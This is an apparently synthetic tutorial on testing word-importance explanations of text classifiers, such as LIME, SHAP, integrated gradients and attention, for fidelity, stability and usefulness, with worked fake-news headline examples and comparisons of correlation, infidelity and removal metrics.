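# Evaluating explanations of text classifiers: fidelity, stability and usefulness to fact-checkers

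## Text classifiers, word-importance explanations and three ways to test them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and models that sort news stories into "false" and "true". Most text classifiers today are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from the parameters, so researchers compute explanations. The usual kind gives each word an importance score, a number for how much the word counted towards the decision, and shows the scores as colours over the text. Most such explanations are post hoc, meaning that a method separate from the classifier computes them after training.

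*New explainability method for BERT-based model in fake news detection* gives typical output. For a fake headline about WikiLeaks, the words with the most impact were "Exposes", "Wikileaks" and "Presstitutes", which seem like reasons to distrust it. For a genuine New York Times headline about a Supreme Court nomination, three of the five highlighted words were names, which are an odd reason to believe a headline. Either the explanation is wrong about the classifier or the classifier does rely on names, and the highlighting alone cannot show which.

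### From a headline to a probability

A neural classifier cuts the text into words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and combines the lists through many layers of arithmetic. At the end comes one raw score per category, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. With two categories, the probability of "false" is

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{false}}}}{e^{z_{\text{false}}} + e^{z_{\text{true}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{false}} - z_{\text{true}})}}$$

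The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so many two-category classifiers output that difference as a single logit $z$. If $z = 2.5$, then $e^{-2.5}$ is about 0.082, and the probability of "false" is $1/1.082$, or about 92%. A logit of 0 gives exactly 50%.

The curve flattens towards its ends, so the same change in the logit changes the probability less there. Suppose deleting a word lowers the logit by 1. Starting from 2.5, the probability drops from 0.92 to 0.82. Starting from 5, it drops from 0.993 to 0.982, and the word's contribution looks about a tenth as large. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of importance-score methods, takes the logit of the target category as the quantity to explain. Others explain the probability, and this choice can change how the same explanations rank.

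### Five ways to score the words

The simplest method is leave-one-out. Delete one word, run the classifier again and record the change:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without word } i)$$

Scoring each word in a twelve-word headline by deleting it takes thirteen runs of the classifier, one on the full headline and one for each deletion. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a version that measures the relative change in the log-probability of the correct category. They found that scores can be negative. In a review calling a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", erasing "revelatory" helped the model correctly classify the review as negative. The method can miss important words when they are redundant. For example, a toy classifier might have a logit of 2.5 if a headline contains "shocking" or "exposed" or both, and 0 otherwise.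 If a headline contains both words, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they account for the whole decision. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, trace the problem to an assumption that words act independently.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without examining its internals. LIME makes many copies of the text, deletes many words at random from each, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model can use only a limited number of words, and its coefficients become the importance scores. It is meant to match the classifier near this one text and may be badly wrong elsewhere.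 Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, used about 1,000 altered copies per article and showed up to 20 words. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same text can give somewhat different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty from training the linear model.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Start with no words, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each word with the change in output when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. For $M$ words, with $f(S)$ the output when only the words in set $S$ are present, that average is

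$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

In the toy classifier, whichever of "shocking" and "exposed" is added first gets the full 2.5 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 1.25. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this averaging is the only additive scoring rule with three properties they consider desirable. One is that the scores and a base value (the average output when no word is known) add up to the model's actual output. Even twenty words have more than a million subsets, so in practice everyone approximates the scores. Siwek and colleagues allowed 100 masked variants per article, for articles of up to 750 tokens. Someone must also decide how to represent a "missing" word, since most classifiers have no built-in way to mark a word as absent.

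Integrated gradients works from inside the network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes, and the obvious idea is to score each word by its gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why that fails with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 plainly changed the output. Their remedy is to pick a neutral baseline $x'$, for text usually an embedding of all zeros, and collect gradients along the straight line from there to the real input $x$:

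$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average gradient along the line is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Adding the scores for all the numbers in a word's embedding gives one score for that word. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The points along the line are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any actual text, which is one reason researchers have proposed variants for language.

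An attention heatmap needs hardly any extra computation because it displays numbers the classifier already computes. An attention layer summarises the text as a weighted average over word positions. It computes a relevance value $u_i$ for each position and converts these values to weights, $\alpha_i = e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$, which are positive and add up to one. The heatmap colours each word by its weight. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes one design that uses redder highlighting for higher weights. Because all the weights are positive, they cannot show whether a word pushed the classifier towards "false" or "true". Transformers, the dominant kind of language network, have many sets of attention weights across many layers, so somebody has to choose which to display or how to average them. Researchers also dispute whether the weights explain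 the decision at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) built two very different heatmaps for one film review without changing the prediction.

These methods often disagree, and that does not always mean one of them is wrong. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. The output rises by 1. Integrated gradients credits all of that rise to the smaller input, while SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, credits half to each. Both sets of scores correctly add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour their own method on other grounds, concede that a preference here seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical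 rankings. They conclude that every method builds in assumptions, such as the choice of baseline or what it means for a word to be absent, and that a heatmap means little unless its makers report them.

### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without describing the model accurately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separate words for the two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Fidelity, which they and many others call faithfulness, is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

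A hypothetical classifier has learned to detect a news agency's name and nothing else. Its logit for "false" is −3 when the name is present and 2.5 when it is absent. Given the headline "Shocking secret deal exposed", which doesn't name the agency, it returns "false" with a probability of 92%. An explanation highlights "shocking" and "secret". Most readers would find this convincing, since sensational wording is a familiar mark of junk news. Yet deleting both words leaves the logit at 2.5, while adding the agency's name lowers the probability of "false" to about 5%. The explanation is highly plausible but has no fidelity. Leave-one-out would correctly score every word in the headline at zero, although this would look like an error.

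The example is simplified but realistic. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake news articles on which Siwek and colleagues ran their explanations. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Yet removing it barely lowers a simple classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of missed fakes and false alarms on which 1 is perfect. The score goes from 0.9935 to 0.9886. The remaining signal is house style, spread over many words. "Said" and the names of weekdays point to real articles, while "video" and "featured image" point to fake ones. After Verma cleaned the data and deleted the thousand most predictive words, the score was still 0.926. When Verma moved classifiers from this corpus to a separate set of fact-checked political statements, their ability to rank false statements above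 true ones fell close to chance. An accurate explanation of such a model would have to convey a diffuse preference for one publisher's style, which is harder to show with coloured highlighting than a single tag is.

An implausible explanation can reveal a fault in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Anyone judging the explanation by its plausibility would have marked it down and missed this fault.

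For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of fidelity, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with words that humans have marked as "correct", since an explanation must work even when the model is wrong. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. The same concern applies to language models that justify their answers in prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites recent experiments in which people often found such justifications persuasive even when the answer was incorrect.

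### Three tests, and why one cannot stand in for another

A fidelity test checks whether the importance scores match what the model computes, typically by changing words and observing the output. A stability test makes a small change to the text, such as a typo or a synonym, and checks whether the explanation stays much the same when the predicted category doesn't change. A usefulness test gives the explanation to people doing a task and measures whether they do it better, rather than asking them whether it helped.

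Stability is easy to achieve without fidelity. A program that always highlights words from a fixed list of sensational terms would pass most stability tests without using the classifier at all. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, as the toy classifier that outputs 2.5 for "shocking" or "exposed" shows. If a text contains both words and "shocking" is misspelled so that the classifier no longer recognises it, the output is still 2.5. But the output now depends only on "exposed", whose SHAP score doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, so the explanation correctly reflects a change in the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers often treat different explanations for similar inputs and outputs as proof of low fidelity. That inference holds only if the model computes similar outputs in similar ways, which neural networks may not do.

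An explanation can also help people even if it misrepresents how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions shown with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier made its predictions.

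In their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examine the reverse failure. Some systems have one component that selects words and another that classifies from the selected words alone, so the highlight shows exactly what the second component received. But the selector could signal its verdict by position, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one category and the end for the other. The highlight would then have perfect fidelity in the accepted sense, but the user would learn nothing from it. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this could happen by training a separate model to predict such a system's decisions from the positions of the highlights, with the words hidden. On film reviews, the model scored 69 for one system, against a chance level of 50. This shows that nothing in the system's design prevented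 it from using the positions, but does not prove that it used them.

Newer experiments support the same conclusion. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training vision models to rely on the intended evidence, and found that one of them could make models more robust to a misleading shortcut while lowering the fidelity of their explanations. It also notes that a high-fidelity explanation may accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong evidence. On usefulness, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which several kinds of language-model explanation could make people worse at spotting incorrect answers. Explanations that gave the case both for and against the answer produced the least false trust.

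Fact-checking is a hard setting for all three tests because the user must defend the verdict in public. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, describe justification as part of the journalist's job. Fact-checkers publish their reasons along with their ratings, and PolitiFact commits to weighing a claim's exact wording, its context and when the speaker made it. A fact-checker could not publish "the model reacted to the word 'shocking'" as a reason. Deciding whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text, but a word-importance explanation only identifies words within it. At best, it helps a fact-checker decide how much weight to give the classifier's warning before looking for that evidence.

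## Measuring fidelity by correlating importance with the model's logit

A fidelity test compares the importance scores with some quantity from the classifier. The most direct one is the leave-one-out fall, which is how far deleting a word lowers the logit of the predicted category. If the scores match what the classifier computes, words with higher scores should cause larger falls. A correlation coefficient measures that agreement, from 1 (perfect) through 0 (none) to −1 (perfectly reversed).

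*Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes the origins of such measures as unclear. Several groups have since written their own versions under similar names, so "faithfulness correlation" may refer to different tests in different papers.

### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the full text and note the category it predicts. Keep to that category throughout.
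2. Delete the first word, run the classifier again and record how far the logit of that category falls. Put the word back and do the same with the next one.
3. Correlate the falls with the importance scores.
4. Repeat for every text in the sample and average the correlations.
5. Do it all again with random scores in place of the explanation.

With $z_c$ for the logit of the predicted category, $s_i$ for the importance score of word $i$ and bars for averages over the words of the text, the fall and the correlation are

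$$d_i = z_c(x) - z_c(x \text{ without word } i), \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}}$$

The measurement should follow the same category throughout, because deleting a word can change the verdict. Suppose deleting a word lowers the probability of "false" from 0.60 to 0.40. Someone who records the probability of whichever category is ahead will see 0.60 both times and conclude that the word had no effect.

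The explanation and the deletions must also use the same units. Transformers split rare words into pieces, and many explanation methods score each piece. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of explanation methods for models that read documents, averages the scores within a word so that a word doesn't look important merely because it has many pieces. When the test deletes whole words, summing the scores seems more natural, since the fall in the logit also comes from losing all the pieces at once. The choice between averaging and summing changes the correlation.

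Longer texts need more model runs. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, counted an average of 20 deletions for single sentences from film reviews, 48 for news items and 193 for full-length reviews. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives a faster, randomised algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out values of a text together. Apart from logarithmic factors, the compute required is the size of the model's computation divided by an accuracy setting, and the algorithm doesn't need a separate run for each token.

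Assigning importance scores at random gives the correlation to expect from a worthless explanation. Chan and colleagues do this by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each token. Shuffling the explanation's own scores among the tokens is a closer comparison, because it keeps the same set of scores and changes only which token gets which score.

### A four-word example

Take a classifier that simply adds up contributions from words. For the headline "Doctors hide shocking cure", its logit for "false" is 2.5. That consists of a bias of −1.0, which every text gets, plus 0.2, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.8 for the four words. Two explanations compete:

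| Word | Logit without it | Fall | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| hide | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| shocking | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| cure | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The falls average 0.875 and A's scores average 0.45. Subtract the averages, multiply the differences word by word and add up:

$$(-0.35)(-0.675) + (0.05)(0.025) + (0.45)(0.725) + (-0.15)(-0.075) = 0.575$$

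The squared differences add up to 0.35 for A and 0.9875 for the falls, and the square root of their product is 0.588. So $r$ is 0.575/0.588, or 0.98. The same steps for B give −0.065/0.222, or −0.29. B ranks "Doctors" first, though that word contributes least, and "hide" last, though that word contributes second most. A's scores are little more than half the size of the falls, but this doesn't affect $r$ because correlation does not depend on scale.

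There are 24 ways to arrange four scores, and A's arrangement gives the highest correlation, so a random shuffle of A's scores would match it about 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.98 on one short headline is therefore weak evidence of fidelity.

### Logit or probability

Many published versions record the probability of the predicted category instead of its logit. In the example, that probability starts at 0.924, and deleting the four words lowers it by 0.015, 0.092, 0.213 and 0.079. "Shocking" appears fourteen times as influential as "Doctors" when measured by probability, but eight times when measured by the logit. A's correlation is still 0.98, but B's changes from −0.29 to −0.15, although neither the classifier nor the explanation has changed.

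The distortion comes from the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Near the top, the probability falls short of 1 by about $e^{-z}$, so a deletion that lowers the logit by $d$ lowers the probability by about

$$e^{-z}\,(e^{d} - 1)$$

Raising the bias in the example from −1 to 3 makes the full logit 6.5. Deleting "shocking" still lowers the logit by 1.6, but it lowers the probability only from 0.9985 to 0.9926. The factor $e^{-z}$ is the same for every word in the text, so it doesn't affect the correlation. The factor $e^d - 1$ does, because it exaggerates large falls in the logit more than small ones. Measured by probability, "shocking" now looks about eighteen times as influential as "Doctors".

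Within one text, this usually does modest damage, but rounding can do more. If the classifier in the example reported two decimals, deleting "shocking" would change its output from 1.00 to 0.99, and deleting any other word would appear to change nothing.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same issue for language models. It traces a model's answer to sentences in the documents it was given, by fitting a linear model to the effects of removing sentences. Because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, the linear model predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a two-category classifier, the log-odds are the single logit. With more categories, they are safer than a category's raw logit, which can fall even as the category becomes more probable. This would happen if, for example, deleting a word lowered the logit of "false" by 1 and that of its only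 serious rival, "satire", by 2.

For some classifiers the word scores add up only on the logit scale. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, predict which research papers will attract many citations. Their classifier averages the embeddings of the words in an abstract and applies logistic regression to the average. They prove that the logit of the abstract, $\lambda$, is then exactly the average of the logits $\lambda_i$ that the classifier would give each word on its own. It follows that deleting word $i$ from a text of $N$ words lowers the logit by

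$$d_i = \frac{\lambda_i - \lambda}{N-1}$$

These falls increase linearly with the word logits, so $r$ is exactly 1 on every text where the word logits differ. An evaluator can use such a classifier to check the test code, because any other result means the code has a bug. The formula also shows that a word's logit and the fall from deleting it can have opposite signs. For example, deleting a word raises the text's logit if the word's own logit is positive but below the text's average.

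### Pearson, Spearman or Kendall

The $r$ above is Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the numbers. Spearman's applies the same formula to their ranks. Kendall's is the share of word pairs that the explanation orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Explanation A puts all four words in the right order, so both of its rank correlations are 1. For B, Spearman's is −0.40 and Kendall's is −0.33.

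Chan and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use Spearman's. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) use Kendall's in *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanations, following Jain and Wallace's work on attention heatmaps.

Pearson's $r$ suits a heatmap whose shades readers will compare, but a single word can dominate the coefficient. If one word causes nearly all of the fall in the logit and the explanation finds it, $r$ will be near 1 however badly the explanation orders the rest. Rank measures can give too much weight to unimportant words. Most words in a 300-word article have almost no effect on the logit, but the order among them counts as much as the order at the top. Ties also need a stated rule, since LIME gives no score to words beyond its limit. Reporting a rank measure alongside $r$ requires no extra classifier runs.

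### Signed or absolute scores

Suppose the headline is changed to "Doctors reportedly hide shocking cure", and "reportedly" counts against "false", contributing −1.2 to the logit. The logit is now 1.3. Deleting "reportedly" raises it to 2.5, which counts as a fall of −1.2. An explanation that gives every word its true signed contribution correlates perfectly with the falls. If the explanation gives only the absolute values of the contributions while the falls keep their signs, the correlation drops to 0.21.

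This mismatch can easily arise by accident because many pipelines take absolute values somewhere. Siwek and colleagues, for example, rank words by absolute score before testing their fake-news explanations. Absolute scores are legitimate if the question is which words matter in either direction, and they are the only option for attention weights, which are never negative. The falls in the logit must then be absolute too, but this version of the test cannot detect an explanation that gets the direction wrong, such as one that marks "reportedly" as a reason to call the headline false. *Truthful Meta-Explanations* describes a separate test for this, the Faithfulness Violation Test, which checks whether the sign of each score matches the direction of the word's effect.

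### Deletion or a placeholder

Deleting "hide" leaves "Doctors shocking cure", and a classifier may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing word. Replacing the word with a neutral symbol keeps the other words in position, but the classifier may have seen few texts containing that symbol. Saifullah and colleagues warn that the change in output may then reflect the unusual input rather than the lost information. Before running their benchmark, they test candidate replacements by substituting them for a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features and measuring how well the model still does its task.

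Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and mention a placeholder as an alternative. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* instead gradually reduces the influence of tokens through the model's attention mask, which controls what the model can attend to. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that the ranking of explanation methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed text, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats the replacement as a parameter of the measure.

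Explanation methods also have to represent missing words, and a method that does so in the same way as the test has an advantage. LIME deletes words, while integrated gradients usually starts from embeddings of zeros. Evaluators can guard against this by running the test twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with a placeholder. If the ranking of two explanation methods reverses between the runs, the test doesn't show which is more faithful.

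### One correlation per text, or one for the whole sample

Computing a single correlation over the words of all texts, as one might when the texts are short, can give a badly wrong result. Suppose we add a second headline to the earlier example of explanation B, with every fall and every score a tenth as large. The correlation is −0.29 within each headline but 0.50 over all eight words. The pooled figure is high only because B gives larger scores to the headline with larger falls, not because B identifies which words matter in either headline.

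Such differences of scale are common, because single words tend to matter less in long texts and probabilities barely change in texts where the classifier is nearly certain. Even the averaging classifier of Dvořáčková and colleagues, which has a perfect correlation on each text, would have a correlation below 1 after pooling, because $N$ and $\lambda$ differ from text to text.

The correlation is undefined for a text if every word causes the same fall in the logit or has the same importance score, because the formula then divides by zero. Leaving such texts out of the average without saying so makes an explanation method that often gives every word the same score look better than it is, so the evaluator should report how many there were.

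### CORR and monotonicity

Two published variants appear often enough to have names of their own. Chan and colleagues define the first, CORR (correlation between importance and output probability), as

$$\text{CORR} = -\rho(u, p), \qquad p = [\,p_c(x \setminus x_1),\; p_c(x \setminus x_2),\; \dots\,]$$

Here $u$ lists the importance scores from highest to lowest, $x_k$ is the $k$-th most important token, $p_c(x \setminus x_k)$ is the probability of the predicted category without that token, and $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation. The minus sign is there because deleting an important token should leave a low probability.

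Their prose does not match their formula. They describe the probability "when the most important token is continuously removed", which suggests deleting the top token, then the second as well, and so on until nothing remains. The formula deletes one token at a time, and the source they cite for the measure confirms that this is the correct procedure. In that source, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) replace the most important feature with a neutral value, record the probability, and restore the feature before moving to the next. The cumulative reading has nevertheless spread to *Truthful Meta-Explanations* and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), which both describe the measure as continuous removal of the most important elements.

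Monotonicity really is cumulative. Arya and colleagues start from an input with every feature set to its neutral value, put back the features with positive scores from least to most important, and check whether the probability keeps rising. Chan and colleagues turn this into a correlation:

$$\text{MONO} = \rho(u, p), \qquad p = [\,p_c(x),\; p_c(x \setminus x_{:1}),\; p_c(x \setminus x_{:2}),\; \dots\,]$$

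where $x_{:k}$ stands for the $k$ most important tokens together. On the headline "Doctors hide shocking cure", the variants come out as follows:

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with falls in the logit | 0.98 | −0.29 |
| CORR by the formula, one word at a time | 0.98 | −0.15 |
| CORR by the prose, cumulative | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Monotonicity | 0.99 | 0.96 |

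Someone who implements the cumulative reading and keeps the minus sign will reject both explanations, including the good one. Without the minus sign, both would pass, and B would score slightly higher. This is because every word in this headline is evidence for "false", so each further deletion lowers the probability, whatever the order. The scores also fall because they are sorted from high to low, so the two sequences correlate strongly even if the explanation is nonsense.

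Monotonicity has the same problem, since B gets 0.96 although it puts the least important word first. A still scores higher than B, which may explain why monotonicity got a respectable result in Chan and colleagues' comparison of measures, though Saifullah and colleagues list it as unreliable. Even a value as high as 0.96 means little until it is compared with what shuffled scores get on the same text.

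### Infidelity

Correlation has a blind spot for size, and an explanation with all its scores ten times too large gets the same $r$. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error directly. For an explanation $\Phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input,

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

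For text, $I$ can be a list with a 1 for each word to delete and a 0 for each word to keep. The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is then the sum of the deleted words' scores, which predicts how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better.

If $I$ deletes one word of the headline at a time, A's scores differ from the four falls in the logit by 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. A's infidelity is the average of the squares of these differences, 0.23, and B's is 0.68. Doubling all of A's scores reduces its infidelity to 0.02 and leaves its correlation at 0.98. An explanation that gives every word a score of 0.875 has an infidelity of 0.25, almost as good as A's, even though it does not distinguish between the words. So infidelity is informative for methods whose scores are in units of the logit, such as SHAP or integrated gradients.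 For attention weights, which add up to one, it mostly measures a mismatch of units.

The definition does not specify the distribution of $I$, which Sarpong and Commey call the measure's main limitation. A test that adds small random noise and a test that deletes words can therefore both be called infidelity. Saifullah and colleagues found that the version that adds noise to the replacement values was unreliable.

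### Explanations that win by construction

Leave-one-out is itself an explanation method, and its scores are the falls in the logit. Its correlation is therefore exactly 1 for any classifier, on any text where the falls differ. This follows from the definition, so it is not evidence of fidelity. CORR has the same flaw if leave-one-out uses probabilities. Each score is then $p_c(x)$ minus the corresponding entry of $p$, so the scores have a correlation of $-1$ with $p$, which CORR's minus sign turns into 1. Word omission, one of the explanation methods in Chan and colleagues' experiments, computes its scores this way.

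The problem extends beyond leave-one-out. Yeh and colleagues prove which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity for various choices of $I$. If $I$ blanks out one feature at a time, the best explanation is leave-one-out. If $I$ removes groups of features with the weights from SHAP's formula, it is the Shapley values that SHAP approximates. If $I$ is a vanishingly small change to one feature, it is the plain gradient. The choice of $I$ therefore largely determines which method scores best. In *DocXEval*, occlusion, which scores features by blanking them out, was the most faithful of thirteen methods. Its lead may be partly real and partly due to its similarity to measures that also blank out features.

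Evaluators can still report leave-one-out as a ceiling, provided they don't rank it against the other methods. The correlation then measures how closely a faster explanation approximates leave-one-out, which can be useful to know. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) use leave-one-out as a training target in *Jevidence*. They work with classifiers built from language models that return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. They train a linear formula to predict, from the model's attention weights, how much the probability of the chosen answer falls when one passage is removed. Their training objective is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual falls, computed for each text and then averaged. The formula adds 2% to 7% to the classifier's running time, while leave-one-out takes more than thirty times as long.

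### Redundant words

The leave-one-out falls may themselves misrepresent what the classifier computes. Suppose the toy classifier adds 3 to the logit if a headline contains "shocking", "exposed" or both. In "Shocking secret cure exposed", "secret" adds another 0.4, "cure" adds 0.1 and the usual bias is −1.0, so the logit is 2.5. Removing "secret" lowers the logit by 0.4 and removing "cure" lowers it by 0.1, but removing either "shocking" or "exposed" doesn't change it, because the remaining word still adds 3.

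A reasonable explanation now fails the test. SHAP splits the 3 evenly between the first and last words, giving the four words scores of 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 1.5. These scores have a correlation of −0.64 with the falls in the logit, while an explanation that highlights only "secret" has a correlation of 0.97. Leave-one-out assumes that words act independently. News classifiers may often violate this assumption, since the house style that Verma found in ISOT shows in many words at once.

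Deleting several words at once improves the test. The redundant headline has sixteen possible combinations of present and absent words. When we sum the scores of the words present in each combination and correlate the sums with the logit, SHAP's scores now reach 0.82 and the leave-one-out scores only 0.16. Longer texts have too many combinations to try them all, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw combinations at random and compute Spearman's correlation between the summed scores and the probability of the original answer. They call this the linear datamodeling score, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists it among the current measures for language models. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes Faithfulness Correlation, which also compares scores with how much the prediction changes when the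 corresponding parts of the input are changed.

Testing with random deletions is still circular. ContextCite learns its scores by fitting a linear model to random deletions, so a test on new random deletions favours it, much as single deletions favour leave-one-out. Additive scores also can't exactly represent a case where either word is enough, which is why SHAP reaches only 0.82.

Cheng and colleagues give some idea of how much redundancy matters in practice. They sorted 3,279 questions, each with a document in which people had marked the relevant evidence, by how the model responded to deletions. When deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, leave-one-out ranked a marked passage first almost as often as their own method, trailing by 1.2 percentage points on one model and 4.6 on another. When deleting any single marked passage had no such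 effect, leave-one-out trailed by 20 to 30 points on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second.

That comparison needs care, because human marks show which passages are relevant to the question, not which ones the model used. The model could answer some questions in the second group without the document, and for those the faithful result is to find no important passage. Redundancy is clear when the answer's probability held up after any single deletion but dropped when all the marked passages were deleted together. On those questions too, leave-one-out was at least 20 points behind.

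### Short texts

Headlines and social media posts contain few words to correlate. Randomly shuffling the scores of an $n$-word text gives values of $r$ that average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four words, 0.23 for twenty and 0.07 for two hundred.

Attanasio and colleagues show six explanations of the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment classifier rated 92% positive. Kendall's correlations with the leave-one-out scores run from −0.81 for one gradient method to 0.52 for a version of integrated gradients, with SHAP at 0.43. The sentence has only seven tokens, or 21 pairs, so about 7% of all possible orderings reach 0.52 or more, and the best of six sets of random scores would do so about a third of the time. The explanation that scored 0.52 also did poorly on the library's removal tests, so it probably came first by luck. The −0.81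 is harder to attribute to chance, since only about one random ordering in 190 is that low. A likely cause is that the method's signs are reversed for the chosen category.

Averaging over many texts reduces the noise. With 100 four-word headlines, the mean correlation for random importance scores is centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a mean of 0.1 is within the range of chance. With 1,000 headlines the standard deviation is below 0.02, and the same 0.1 would be a weak but real association. To compare two explanation methods, an evaluator should run both on the same headlines and calculate the difference in correlation for each headline. Some headlines are harder for every method, and taking differences removes that part of the variation.

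## Removal tests, and what to do when fidelity measures disagree

A removal test deletes the words an explanation ranks highest, or keeps only those words, and measures how the classifier's output changes. It checks only the top of the ranking, whereas a correlation checks every word. Because it deletes several words together, it can also catch redundant words that leave-one-out misses. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced the two standard versions as part of a benchmark of seven language tasks. They called the best way to measure fidelity "an open question", and it remains unresolved.

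### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and decision flip

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the category the classifier predicts for the full text, and let $R$ be the $k$ words with the highest importance scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those words and $p(R)$ is the probability when only those words remain. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the words. Low sufficiency means that the words alone nearly reproduce the prediction, so the name is misleading: a large value means the words are *not* sufficient. Both can be negative, because deleting or isolating words can make the classifier more confident.

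An explanation that marks the whole text does as well as possible on sufficiency and usually on comprehensiveness too, so a fair comparison has to fix $k$. DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average length of the evidence that people had marked in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they also averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

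$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[p(x) - p(x \setminus R_i)\bigr]$$

with $R_i$ the words missing at step $i$. Decision flip ignores the probabilities and counts how many top-ranked words must go before the predicted category changes.

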